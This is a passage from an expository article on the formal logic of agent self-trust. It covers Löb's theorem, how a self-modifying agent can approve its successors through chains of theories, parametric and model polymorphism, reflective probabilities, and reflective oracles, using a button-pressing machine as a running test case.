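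Fallenstein and Soares extend the method from safety goals to expected utility. They weight future steps as Orseau and Ring do, and assume that a computer can calculate the weights, their finite sum and the utility at each step. An action a is then at least as good as the default if, for all numbers T and T′,

(a's weighted utility up to step T) + (all weight after T) ≥ (the default's weighted utility up to step T′).

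The claim that an action earns at least as much as the default has the form "for all k, a checkable property holds". For example, let the weights be ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and let the default earn 0.5 at every step, for a total of 0.5. An action that earns 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step also totals 0.5, so no finite stage refutes the claim. If the action earns 0 at the second step too, it can total at most 0.25. The default has already earned 0.5 × (½ + ¼) = 0.375 by then, so the claim is refuted. This check depends on discounting, which the original button task does not allow.

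### How much a computable chain can trust

Łełyk and Walsh describe how far such chains can be strengthened. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for all k, a checkable property holds", and 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for all j there is a k such that a checkable property holds". The table shows what each theory can trust the next one about, and whether a computer could list the theories in such a chain.

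| Each theory is, and proves the next to be | Most complex statements it can trust | Computable endless chain |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | for all k, … | exists |
| 1-consistent | for all j there is a k, … | exists |
| 2-consistent | for all i there is a j such that for all k, … | impossible |

Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved the impossibility result. Chains of 2-consistent theories do exist if more complicated definitions are allowed, but an agent has to compute which theory its successor will use.

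A 1-consistent chain covers "the button is eventually pressed" without bringing back endless waiting, because a 1-consistent theory proves no false statement of this kind. Suppose the machine searches for a proof for a limited time each day, and on day 0 finds a T₀ proof that a press will come later. The conclusion is true, so the machine does press on some later day, when it has not found a proof in time that would allow it to wait. Although each theory trusts the next, the machine cannot find the proofs quickly enough to wait for ever. The unsound chain of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff does not prevent endless waiting, since a short argument of the same form works in it every day.

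### An unspecified level of trust

All these chains require each successor to use a different theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second construction, parametric polymorphism, allows every version to use the same one. It adds to a theory such as PA a constant κ that stands for a natural number, without specifying which, and for every formula φ the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ stands for provability in the new theory itself. If the theory proves something about κ, and κ is positive, then the same thing is true of the number one smaller.

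The axiom holds for every value of κ, by induction. If κ is 0, the axiom's condition fails, so the axiom is true. Suppose the theory is true when κ is 4. Then everything it proves about κ is true of 4, which is what the axiom requires when κ is 5. The same step leads from any number to the next. Löb's theorem does not cause a contradiction, because the theory cannot prove κ > 0. If it could, it would also prove, for each statement that does not mention κ, that the statement is true if provable, and Löb's theorem would apply.

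Consider an agent that may act only if it proves that its action is safe for κ steps. Its successor will follow the same rule. The present agent can approve the successor as follows:

- If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
- If κ is positive, the agent checks that the present step is safe. From the next step on, the successor acts only on a proof of safety for κ steps, and the axiom turns this into safety for κ − 1 steps. Together with the present step, that makes κ.

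The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument. Neither the theory nor the rule changes, so this can continue indefinitely without any loss of mathematical strength. People outside the system can see that κ could be any number, so they know the agents are safe for any number of steps.

For the button machine, the corresponding goal is "if κ is positive, the button is pressed on one of the κ days starting today". A theorem has to hold for every value of κ, and when κ is 1 the machine must press the button today. It can't validly prove the goal if it waits, so it presses at once and passes the test. So the construction works for goals that, if they fail, fail at some definite step. It is also unclear what an agent that accepts a theory about κ would believe, since κ corresponds to nothing in the agent's world.

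### Reflection inside a proof assistant

Proof assistants raise the same questions in working software, because their users want to use a proof checker to verify itself. HOL (higher-order logic) is a family of proof assistants. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes one of them, HOL Light, whose logical core is about 400 lines of code. Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this core, leaving out the part that handles definitions. Ramana Kumar and colleagues later included definitions, and showed that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar then derived the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

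Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish the HOL in which they write their proofs from a second, "inner" HOL formalized within it. Their reflection principle combines two results. The first is a soundness theorem, which states that everything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it. The second is that ⌜φ⌝, the inner-HOL counterpart of a sentence φ, is true in one particular model if and only if φ holds. Their software proves this for a given φ by mapping the numbers and functions φ mentions to sets in that model. Together, the two results imply "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ". The software can prove this implication even when φ is false. It consists of about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

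By Gödel's theorem, this requires an extra assumption, and Fallenstein and Kumar assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal. The proof of ⌜φ⌝ cannot use that assumption. More generally, assuming n + 1 such cardinals lets them trust proofs that assume n, so the number falls with each step and the chain of trust is again finite.

Model polymorphism, an idea from earlier work by Fallenstein and Soares, makes the number of cardinals a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version, including the part that decides on replacements. Let Safe(t, v) mean "version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates", and let C(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The system installs v only with a proof of

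∀t (C(t) → Safe(t, v)).

Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle then gives ∀t (C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)), which requires one more cardinal. But the current version also has one more update to account for, since it is safe for t + 1 updates if its own behaviour is safe and every version it installs is safe for t updates. The extra cardinal and the extra update cancel, so the current version meets the same condition it imposes on its successor. Each later version can repeat the argument. The proof may use a slightly different model of inner HOL for each t, hence the name.

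The final guarantee needs C(t) for every t. This follows if a Mahlo cardinal exists, which set theorists commonly study but which is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal. As with κ, the method suits goals that a designer can divide into finitely many updates at a time. If Safe(t, v) instead means "v or one of the next t versions presses the button", the case t = 0 requires v itself to press, so the button machine cannot leave the task to a later version. It passes the test but again forgoes a harmless delay.

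Other proof assistants have stricter limits. Nuprl has a rule that infers φ from a proof that φ is provable, but each use of the rule has a level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels. Milawa can replace its whole proof checker if given a proof that everything the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. This requires no stronger axioms, because it compares two kinds of provability and does not involve truth. But it also excludes any new checker that proves more than the old one. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest requiring a proof that the new checker accepts only true statements, so that it could prove more than the old one.

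### Assertible instead of true

Weaver keeps a single theory and weakens the conclusion that an agent draws from a proof. In place of truth he uses assertibility: a sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In what follows, J⌜A⌝ means "A is assertible". The sentence A may itself contain J. Weaver's axioms are:

- J⌜A ∨ B⌝ ↔ J⌜A⌝ ∨ J⌜B⌝;
- J⌜A ∧ B⌝ ↔ J⌜A⌝ ∧ J⌜B⌝;
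- ∃n J⌜A(n̄)⌝ → J⌜∃n A(n)⌝;
- J⌜∀n A(n)⌝ ↔ ∀n J⌜A(n̄)⌝;
- J⌜A → B⌝ → (J⌜A⌝ → J⌜B⌝);
- capture: A → J⌜A⌝.

Weaver keeps excluded middle for ordinary arithmetic but uses intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain J. Two justifications may depend on each other, and then "A is assertible" may not have a definite truth value.

There is no axiom J⌜A⌝ → A, which Weaver calls release. Adopting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including any that use release. A variant of the liar, the sentence L defined as "L is not assertible", shows what would go wrong.

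1. Assume L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. This is a contradiction, so ¬L holds.
2. With release, J⌜L⌝ would imply L. Since L is false, L would not be assertible.
3. But "L is not assertible" is L itself, which contradicts step 1.

Without release, the argument ends at step 1. The theory proves ¬L. It also proves that if L were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible, but it does not prove that L is not assertible. Excluded middle would make a contradiction assertible even without release.

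The theory can then endorse all its own theorems in one sentence. Weaver starts with a theory S that contains PA, adds J and its axioms, and includes one further axiom, that all the others are assertible. By capture, this further axiom is assertible too. The theory now goes through an arbitrary proof line by line. Every axiom is assertible, and if A and A → B are assertible, so is B. It therefore proves

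∀x (□x → J(x)),

where □ stands for provability in the whole extended theory. It even proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because without release the theory cannot go on to prove that it is consistent.

Weaver also shows that if S is sound, the extended theory doesn't prove any false sentence A of arithmetic, or J⌜A⌝, J⌜J⌜A⌝⌝ and so on. The proof marks false sentences in stages, starting with false equations, and marks J⌜A⌝ one stage after A. Weaver checks that no axiom is ever marked and that the rules of proof never lead from unmarked sentences to a marked one. Consistency of S would not be enough, because if S is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

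To use this, Weaver adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, J⌜A⌝ permits it too. This resolves his four cases of missing self-trust. If the machine M learns that A has a proof, then A is assertible and M may act. If M knows that every instance A(n̄) has a proof, then every instance is assertible, and the fourth axiom makes ∀n A(n) assertible. If M proves "A is true or A has a proof", then A is assertible either way, by capture if A is true and by the theorem above if A has a proof.

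The rule does not solve the problem of delegation. Suppose the button machine may wait if it proves J⌜Done(n+1)⌝, and tomorrow's version follows the same rule. Today's machine can conclude only that J⌜Done(n+2)⌝ is assertible, which has one J too many, and it cannot remove that J without release. If the designers allow any fixed number of Js, the machine still cannot determine how many tomorrow's version will use. It therefore cannot approve a copy of itself in this way. It does pass the button test, because any proof it waits on concerns a press that will happen.

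To permit delegation, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that κ₁ Js stand in front of the goal. Its successor needs κ₂ Js. Since the successor acts only on a proof, the first agent can add one J to the successor's κ₂ and obtain the κ₁ it needs. Every agent can approve the next in the same way. The axioms about the constants are consistent because any finite number of them hold for suitable ordinary natural numbers. However, no ordinary natural numbers satisfy all of them, since the sequence would have to decrease forever.

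This version fails the button test. If waiting means activating the next agent, the first agent knows that the second will either press or wait, and will have a proof that its choice makes a press assertible κ₂ times over. So the first agent may wait, and so may every agent after it, which means the button may never be pressed. Weaver's guarantee against false conclusions covers any ordinary number of Js, but κ₁ has to be larger than every ordinary number. He acknowledges that his system is nonstandard and thinks the delegation problem, as currently posed, is unlikely to have a standard solution.

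## Replacing truth values with probabilities

An agent that relies on proof has no opinion about the many sentences it can neither prove nor refute. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed giving every sentence a probability. They showed that a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still describe its own probabilities almost exactly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* quotes their comparison with approaches like Kripke's, which leave the liar sentence without a truth value. In those languages no predicate tests whether a sentence is undefined, and nothing limits how many sentences stay undefined. They argue that using probabilities loses less, because most meaningful assertions need a probability anyway.

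### Coherent probabilities

Let S be a consistent theory such as ZFC, and let ℙ assign a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence. The assignment is coherent if one can distribute a total weight of 1 over the models of S so that, for every sentence φ, ℙ(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. For example, if the models where φ and ψ both hold have a total weight of 0.2, and those where only φ holds have a total weight of 0.3, then ℙ(φ) = 0.5. A coherent assignment gives every theorem of S probability 1.

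An equivalent definition does not mention models. It requires that theorems of S have probability 1, that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability, and that

ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

Soares's *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how to recover the weights from these conditions. The method is to go through all sentences in some order and, whenever the theory built so far leaves a sentence undecided, add either the sentence or its negation at random, using their probabilities under ℙ conditional on that theory. The resulting complete theory contains φ with probability ℙ(φ). Readers of the walkthrough noticed that the draft's axioms omitted the condition on equivalent sentences, so "φ and ψ" might have had a different probability from "ψ and φ".

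### Knowing a probability almost exactly

To let the agent reason about its own probabilities, the designers add a symbol P to the language, so that P⌜φ⌝ stands for the probability of φ. So far nothing connects this symbol with the actual assignment ℙ. An agent could give φ probability 1 and be certain that P⌜φ⌝ is less than 1. One might therefore require, for all rational numbers a and b, that

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

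No coherent assignment meets this requirement. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C equivalent to P⌜C⌝ < 1, and every possible value of ℙ(C) leads to a contradiction. If ℙ(C) is below 1, the agent is certain that P⌜C⌝ < 1, so it is certain of C, and ℙ(C) is 1. If ℙ(C) is 1, the agent is certain of C and therefore certain that P⌜C⌝ < 1, so ℙ(C) is less than 1 by the "if" direction of the requirement.

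Christiano and his co-authors keep only the other direction, which is their reflection schema:

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

Consider the sentence G that means "my probability is below 0.5".

- If ℙ(G) were 0.7, the agent would be certain that P⌜G⌝ lies between 0.6 and 0.8. It would then be certain that G is false, so ℙ(G) would be 0. The same argument excludes every value above 0.5.
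- If ℙ(G) were 0.3, the agent would be certain that P⌜G⌝ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore certain of G, so ℙ(G) would be 1. This excludes every value below 0.5.
- If ℙ(G) is 0.5, the agent is certain that P⌜G⌝ lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on, but the schema does not make it certain that the value is exactly 0.5.

G is equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < 0.5, so an agent certain that P⌜G⌝ = 0.5 would be certain that G is false, which would bring back the contradiction. Instead, the agent gives probability 0.5 to G and to the equivalent claim that P⌜G⌝ is below 0.5. In half of the models by weight, P⌜G⌝ is a non-standard number infinitesimally below 0.5, meaning that the difference is smaller than every positive rational number.

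The schema also limits how wrong the agent can be about its own probabilities. If it gives any positive probability to a ≤ P⌜φ⌝ ≤ b, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b. If ℙ(φ) were outside that range, the schema would make the agent certain that P⌜φ⌝ lies in a range that doesn't overlap it. Christiano and his co-authors conclude that Tarski's theorem in a sense results from demanding perfect precision, since tolerating an infinitesimal error is enough to overcome the liar paradox.

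### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof treats an assignment as a point with one coordinate for each sentence.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments for the language with P. It is non-empty, it contains every weighted average of its members, and it is compact, which means roughly that it is closed and bounded in the way the next theorem needs.
2. For each ℙ in A, let f(ℙ) be the set of assignments in A that are certain of every true statement of the form a < ℙ(φ) < b, with the symbol P in place of ℙ. This set is non-empty, because one can take a model of S and interpret P as ℙ.
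3. Suppose that ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … approach ℙ, and that members of f(ℙ₁), f(ℙ₂), … approach some assignment ℚ. If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then from some point on a < ℙₙ(φ) < b also holds. The corresponding members of f(ℙₙ) are then certain of a < P⌜φ⌝ < b, and so is ℚ. Hence ℚ is in f(ℙ).
4. Under these conditions, a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives an assignment ℙ that belongs to f(ℙ). This ℙ satisfies the schema.

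Step 3 depends on the strict inequalities. If ℙ(φ) is exactly 0.5, assignments that approach ℙ may give φ probabilities such as 0.49 and 0.499, which never equal 0.5. The proof would therefore fail if f also required certainty about exact values.

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, and no program can compute one. If a program could calculate a coherent assignment to within 0.1, it could accept every sentence with an estimate above 0.5 and reject the rest. It would then accept every theorem of S and reject every sentence S refutes, which a standard result in computability theory rules out for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic. The coherence requirement alone makes the assignment uncomputable, even without the symbol P. For an embedded agent, the 2013 result therefore proves that a certain state of belief is possible but does not show how a machine could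 reach it.

### What the agent cannot believe about itself

The schema describes ℙ from outside, and the agent cannot accept the corresponding general statement about P. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that an agent satisfying the schema must give probability 0 to the claim that P is coherent and satisfies the schema. The post also states, without proof, that an agent can satisfy the schema and be certain that P is coherent.

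The sentence C, "my probability is below 1", shows that an agent whose beliefs satisfy the schema is certain that P does not both satisfy the schema and remain coherent. Under the schema ℙ(C) has to be 1, since any lower value would make the agent certain of C. The agent is therefore certain that P⌜C⌝ < 1. If P satisfied the schema, it would then give probability 1 to "P⌜C⌝ < 1", and if P were also coherent, it would give the same probability to the equivalent sentence C. P⌜C⌝ would then equal 1, which contradicts the agent's certainty that it is below 1.

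This ruled out a plan for increasing the agent's self-trust. The agent was to give its own reflection principle some positive probability and then condition on it repeatedly, which is impossible if the probability is 0. If the principle is weakened to allow a small error in both the range and the certainty, the agent is certain of each particular instance. A commenter on the post recalls an unpublished proof by Christiano that the agent still cannot be certain of the general statement that all instances hold when the permitted error is small enough.

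The sentence C also exposes a problem with infinitely many cases. For each n, the agent is certain that P⌜C⌝ is above 1 − 1/n. It is also certain that P⌜C⌝ is below 1, and therefore that P⌜C⌝ is below 1 − 1/n for some n. It gives this existence claim probability 1, but gives probability 0 to the disjunction of any finite number of its cases. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) calls this a bad failure of the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "φ(n) for some n" to be the limit of the probabilities of "φ(0) or … or φ(n)". The truth theory FS has a similar defect, as does the theory in which a press comes on some day but on no particular day.

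### Waiting with probability 1

Suppose the button machine can consult ℙ and presses on day n unless it is certain of a later press (ℙ(Done(n+1)) = 1). Its theory expresses this rule with the symbol P by stating that, for each n, Press(n) holds if and only if P⌜Done(n+1)⌝ < 1.

1. Suppose that ℙ(Done(n)) < 1 for some day n. Any press on day n+1 or later is also a press on day n or later, so ℙ(Done(n+1)) < 1 as well.
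2. By the schema, the machine is certain that P⌜Done(n+1)⌝ < 1. It is therefore certain that it presses on day n.
3. It follows that ℙ(Done(n)) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.

So ℙ(Done(n)) = 1 for every n. The machine never presses the button, although it is certain every day that the button will be pressed.

Lowering the threshold does not help. If the machine presses only when its probability for a later press is below 0.99, the same steps show that this probability never falls below 0.99, so the machine still never presses. If the probability stays above 0.99 throughout, the schema makes the machine certain, for each day, that no press comes on that day, yet it remains at least 99% confident that a press comes on some day. The Gaifman condition rules out this combination of beliefs, because it requires a machine confident in an eventual press to be confident in a press before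 some definite day.

The machine should distrust these beliefs, but the schema prevents it from doing so. A later version uses the same ℙ, so the machine knows that version's probabilities to within an arbitrarily small error. The 2013 system therefore allows far more trust in an identical successor than ZFC does, and it fails the button test because of this trust.

### Löb's theorem for high probability

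Löb's theorem says that a theory which proves "if φ is provable, then φ" already proves φ. One can ask whether the same holds when "φ has probability at least 0.9" replaces "φ is provable". It does not. Suppose the theory includes the laws of probability for P. It then proves P⌜0 = 1⌝ = 0, so it proves that 0 = 1 does not have probability 0.9 or more. A false condition implies anything, and so the theory proves

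P⌜0 = 1⌝ ≥ 0.9 → 0 = 1.

If the theorem carried over, the theory would have to prove 0 = 1. An agent can therefore be certain that it does not strongly believe a contradiction, whereas a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at introspection, the step from □χ to □□χ. An agent that gives χ a probability of at least 0.9 is certain, by the schema, that P⌜χ⌝ is above 0.9 − ε for every positive rational ε, but it need not be certain that P⌜χ⌝ is at least 0.9. Every other step still holds, but the self-referring sentence in the proof uses an exact threshold, so even an arbitrarily small weakening of the bound blocks the proof.

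In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014), Maurmann recounts that he had hoped to use a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem to settle the probabilities of truth-tellers. Let H be the sentence "H has probability above 0.5". If ℙ(H) is above 0.5, the agent is certain of H, so ℙ(H) is 1. If ℙ(H) is below 0.5, the agent is certain that H is false, so ℙ(H) is 0. The reflection schema leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 as candidates, with no reason to prefer one of them. In classical logic, Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question by showing that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable.

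Maurmann adapted Löb's proof using a sentence L equivalent to "if P⌜L⌝ > 0, then P⌜θ⌝ = 1", where θ is any sentence. Suppose that ℙ(L) > 0. The agent is then certain that P⌜L⌝ > 0, so it gives a positive probability to P⌜θ⌝ = 1. If the agent gives a positive probability to P⌜θ⌝ being in a closed interval, then ℙ(θ) is in that interval. The single value 1 is a closed interval, so ℙ(θ) = 1. Hence if ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1, which is the statement equivalent to L with ℙ in place of P.

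L amounts to "P⌜L⌝ is exactly 0 or P⌜θ⌝ is exactly 1". The schema never makes an agent certain of an exact value, so it does not force the agent to believe L, and it does not follow that ℙ(θ) = 1 for every θ. If ℙ(θ) is below 1, ℙ(L) must be 0. The agent then gives probability 0 to a sentence that is correct about it, just as it is certain of C although ℙ(C) is not below 1. Maurmann accepts this as necessary for consistency and notes that the system has what he calls an anti-Löb principle, under which φ has probability at least a whenever the agent gives any positive probability to "φ has probability at least a".

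Payor's lemma, the simpler route to cooperation between programs, has a probabilistic version because its proof needs no introspection. Let □φ now mean that φ has a probability above some fixed threshold p below 1. If a theory proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, it proves φ. The proof uses only two rules: theorems have probability above p, and if χ provably implies θ, then □χ implies □θ. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) presents this as a basis for cooperation within groups whose members have only probabilistic guarantees about one another. Its author has since called the post's framing somewhat confused. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, an earlier post, points out that the 2013 theorem concerns an agent's knowledge of its own probability values, while the lemma needs knowledge of the rules those values obey. It leaves open whether one can add these rules consistently.

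### Caie's case for incoherent credences

Philosophers came to the same sentences by asking whether a rational person's credences (degrees of belief) must obey the laws of probability. Michael Caie considered a sentence π that means "the believer's credence in π is less than ½". A believer who obeys the laws of probability cannot also know all their own credences exactly, for the same reason that ruled out the two-way requirement on ℙ. In 2013 Caie presented this conflict as a prima facie argument against requiring rational credences to obey those laws.

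He also argued that the standard defences of the laws fail for sentences like π. One defence is that coherent credences are more accurate. A believer's error on a sentence is the squared distance of their credence from 1 if the sentence is true, or from 0 if it is false. By this measure, the most accurate credences in π and ¬π are incoherent. A credence of ½ in π makes π false, so the most accurate credence in ¬π is then 1. These credences add up to 1½ and have a total error of 0.25. The best coherent pair, ½ and ½, also makes π false but has a total error of 0.5.

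Another defence is that incoherent believers will accept bets on which they are sure to lose. But every believer is open to a sure loss on π, so this no longer distinguishes incoherent believers from coherent ones. If the credence in π is below ½, π is true and the believer will sell a bet on it for too little. If the credence is ½ or more, π is false and the believer will pay too much for the bet.

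Bas van Fraassen defends the laws of probability by appealing to calibration. Credences are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims believed to degree 0.7 are true. According to *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (Mahtani 2014), van Fraassen counts believers as irrational if one can tell in advance that no enlarged set of claims would make their credences calibrated, and he derives the laws from this. Caie argues that this defence too must be changed once believers can have credences about their own credences, and that the changed version no longer yields the laws.

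The accuracy calculation scores credences partly on how they influence the facts. A credence of ½ in π scores well partly because it makes π false, but a believer who then has that credence while being certain of ¬π has no evidence that supports both attitudes. The calculation is therefore a better argument about which credences it would be advantageous to have than about which ones the evidence supports.

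Campbell-Moore replies to Caie that the problem comes from how he states introspection, not from the laws of probability. She does not try to ban sentences like π, because they can arise by accident. A candidate for prime minister might remark that he puts little trust in any statement the election's eventual winner makes today. If, unknown to him, he is going to win, his remark is about his own credence in that same remark. A language that excluded such cases would also make it hard to express ordinary generalisations, such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief".

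### Ranges of probability

Her own proposal combines Kripke's staged construction of truth with possible worlds. Each world has fixed ordinary facts and a probability distribution over worlds. "φ has probability at least α" becomes true at a world once the worlds where φ is already true have a total probability of at least α. A sentence that never becomes true or false at some worlds may end up with only a range of probabilities.

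Suppose a coin lands heads in one world and tails in another, and each world has probability ½. The sentence "heads, or the liar is true" is true in the heads world. It has no value in the tails world, because "heads" is false there and the liar never receives a value. The construction therefore determines only that the sentence's probability is between ½ and 1. An agent using this approach has no single probability for such a sentence, whereas Christiano and his co-authors always provide one.

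In this setting, Campbell-Moore states introspection with a truth predicate: if it is true that φ has probability at least α, then the probability of "φ has probability at least α" is 1. It is neither true that π has probability at least ½ nor true that it does not, so the principle does not apply to π and the contradiction disappears. Her semantics can also satisfy a suitable form of the Gaifman condition if the distributions over worlds are countably additive. Her axioms capture the semantics completely only with the ω-rule, which derives "φ(n) for all n" from infinitely many proofs of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. No machine can apply that rule in full, so an embedded agent would have to reason with an incomplete part of the theory.

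### Probabilities from revision

Hannes Leitgeb proposed in 2012 to link probability to truth by requiring that a sentence and the claim that it is true be equally probable:

ℙ(T⌜φ⌝) = ℙ(φ).

Using probabilities instead of truth values replaces the T-sentences, which are inconsistent for the liar, with equations of the form ℙ(T⌜φ⌝) = ℙ(φ). The liar λ is equivalent to ¬T⌜λ⌝, so ℙ(λ) = 1 − ℙ(T⌜λ⌝) = 1 − ℙ(λ), which gives ℙ(λ) = ½.

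These probabilities can be interpreted using revision theory, which repeatedly corrects a guess about which sentences are true. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019) take the probability of a sentence to reflect how often it is true along the resulting sequence of guesses, including stages beyond all the finite ones. The liar alternates between true and false, so it has probability ½, while the truth-teller has probability 0 or 1, depending on the first guess. Leitgeb's equation is natural here because T⌜φ⌝ is true at each finite stage exactly if φ was true one stage earlier, and shifting a sequence by one stage does not change its long-run frequencies.

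Campbell-Moore notes that Leitgeb's 2012 construction, which covers only the finite stages, also violates the Gaifman condition. The sentence M used against FS is a counterexample. M means "for some n, Mₙ is not true", where M₀ is M and each Mₙ₊₁ means "Mₙ is true". FS proves M, and whatever FS proves is true from some finite stage on, so M has probability 1. By Leitgeb's equation, every Mₙ also has probability 1, so "Mₙ is not true" has probability 0 for each n. M therefore has probability 1 even though each of its instances has probability 0.

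### Axioms for an agent's own credences

An agent that has to prove things about its credences needs axioms for them. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) develops such axioms from the similarity between truth and probability 1. Its basic system, RKf, contains arithmetic for the rational numbers, the laws of probability for finitely many sentences, and the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is P⌜φ⌝ = 1. The probability symbol P can apply to sentences that contain P. RKf has no axiom that every sentence with probability 1 is true, because a person may be rationally certain of an observation that turns out to be mistaken.

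RKf is consistent, and both rules that Payor's lemma needs hold in it, so an agent that reasons in RKf can use the probabilistic lemma. The system is much less hospitable to self-knowledge. Adding any one of these principles as an axiom makes it inconsistent:

- if P⌜φ⌝ = 1, then it has probability 1 that P⌜φ⌝ = 1;
- if P⌜φ⌝ < 1, then it has probability 1 that P⌜φ⌝ < 1;
- if it has probability 1 that P⌜φ⌝ < 1, then P⌜φ⌝ < 1.

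One can consistently add the principle that an agent is certain of φ if it is certain that it is certain of φ. All four principles concern exact certainty, which the 2013 schema avoids.

A version of the Löbian obstacle also remains. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent theory extending RKf proves that everything provable in that theory has probability 1. This is because the theory proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. If it also proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then it has probability 1", it would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable and so prove its own consistency. A button machine that reasons in RKf therefore cannot establish in general that it should be certain of whatever tomorrow's version proves, even though certainty is a weaker requirement than truth. It is an open question whether a consistent extension can prove the conditional form, that φ has probability 1 given that φ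 is provable.

Another limitation is that RKf rules out uncertainty about mathematics. For every mathematical formula without P, RKf has an axiom that gives the formula's true instances probability 1. An agent whose credences obey RKf is thus certain of every mathematical truth, including those it cannot prove, and cannot be unsure whether a successor's program ever halts. The assignments of Christiano and his co-authors allow such doubt about any statement that S does not settle.

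A stronger system, RKσ, makes the Gaifman condition an axiom. It is consistent and proves no false mathematical statement, but it is ω-inconsistent because it contains FS. RKσ therefore rules out the 2013 assignment's problem with infinitely many cases but has another form of that problem.

The preprint of this work, *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022), also considers a principle of van Fraassen's about trust over time. It requires today's credence in φ, given that tomorrow's will be a, to equal a, provided that a has a positive probability of being tomorrow's credence. This seems to reverse the usual order, in which earlier credences determine later ones. If today's credence replaces tomorrow's in the principle, the agent must defer to itself. Suppose G is the sentence "my probability is below 0.5". The agent should be certain of G given that its credence in G is 0.3, and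 certain that G is false given that its credence is 0.5 or 0.7. The conditional credence never equals the stated value, so the agent has to give every exact value probability 0. The same reasoning applies to tomorrow's credence if G is about that instead.

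## Modelling a world that contains equally powerful agents

An agent can assign probabilities to programs that might be generating its observations, rather than to sentences, and learn from experience which programs fit. AIXI does this for every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so these environments exclude any world that contains a second AIXI.

### The grain of truth problem

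For most classes of programs, too, an agent that can learn to predict every program in the class lies outside the class. Suppose a computable predictor gives a probability for each next bit of a sequence. Another program can run the predictor and always output the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. This program is also computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. The counting argument about beliefs and states does not explain this difficulty, since there are only as many programs as natural numbers.

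A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a weight and, after each observation, multiplies the weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.01 to "my opponent always plays heads" and 0.99 to "my opponent tosses a fair coin". After ten heads, the first hypothesis has a probability of about 0.91. If its weight had started at 0, it would have stayed at 0. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players of an endlessly repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some positive weight, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

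The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which of those strategies their opponents use. Some small classes have this property. One example, for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, consists of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, one of them is a best response. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that even adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property.

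Adding the missing best response to the class does not help, because the addition can change which strategies are best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how this repeats. If player 2 starts to consider player 1's best strategy, player 2's beliefs change, and its own best strategy may change too. Player 1 may not have considered that new strategy, and so on. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the best strategies for players whose beliefs are defined over that class.

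### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to give programs consistent beliefs about each other. Their programs can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A question to O consists of a program M, which may itself consult O, and a rational number p. The oracle is reflective if it answers as follows:

- 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p;
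- 0 if M outputs 1 with probability below p;
- either 0 or 1, possibly at random, if the probability is exactly p.

A program can use O to estimate the probability that another program outputs 1. It queries O on whether the probability is above ½, then above ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty queries narrow the probability down to about one part in a million. The first program never runs the other one, so two programs can estimate each other's probabilities without starting an endless loop.

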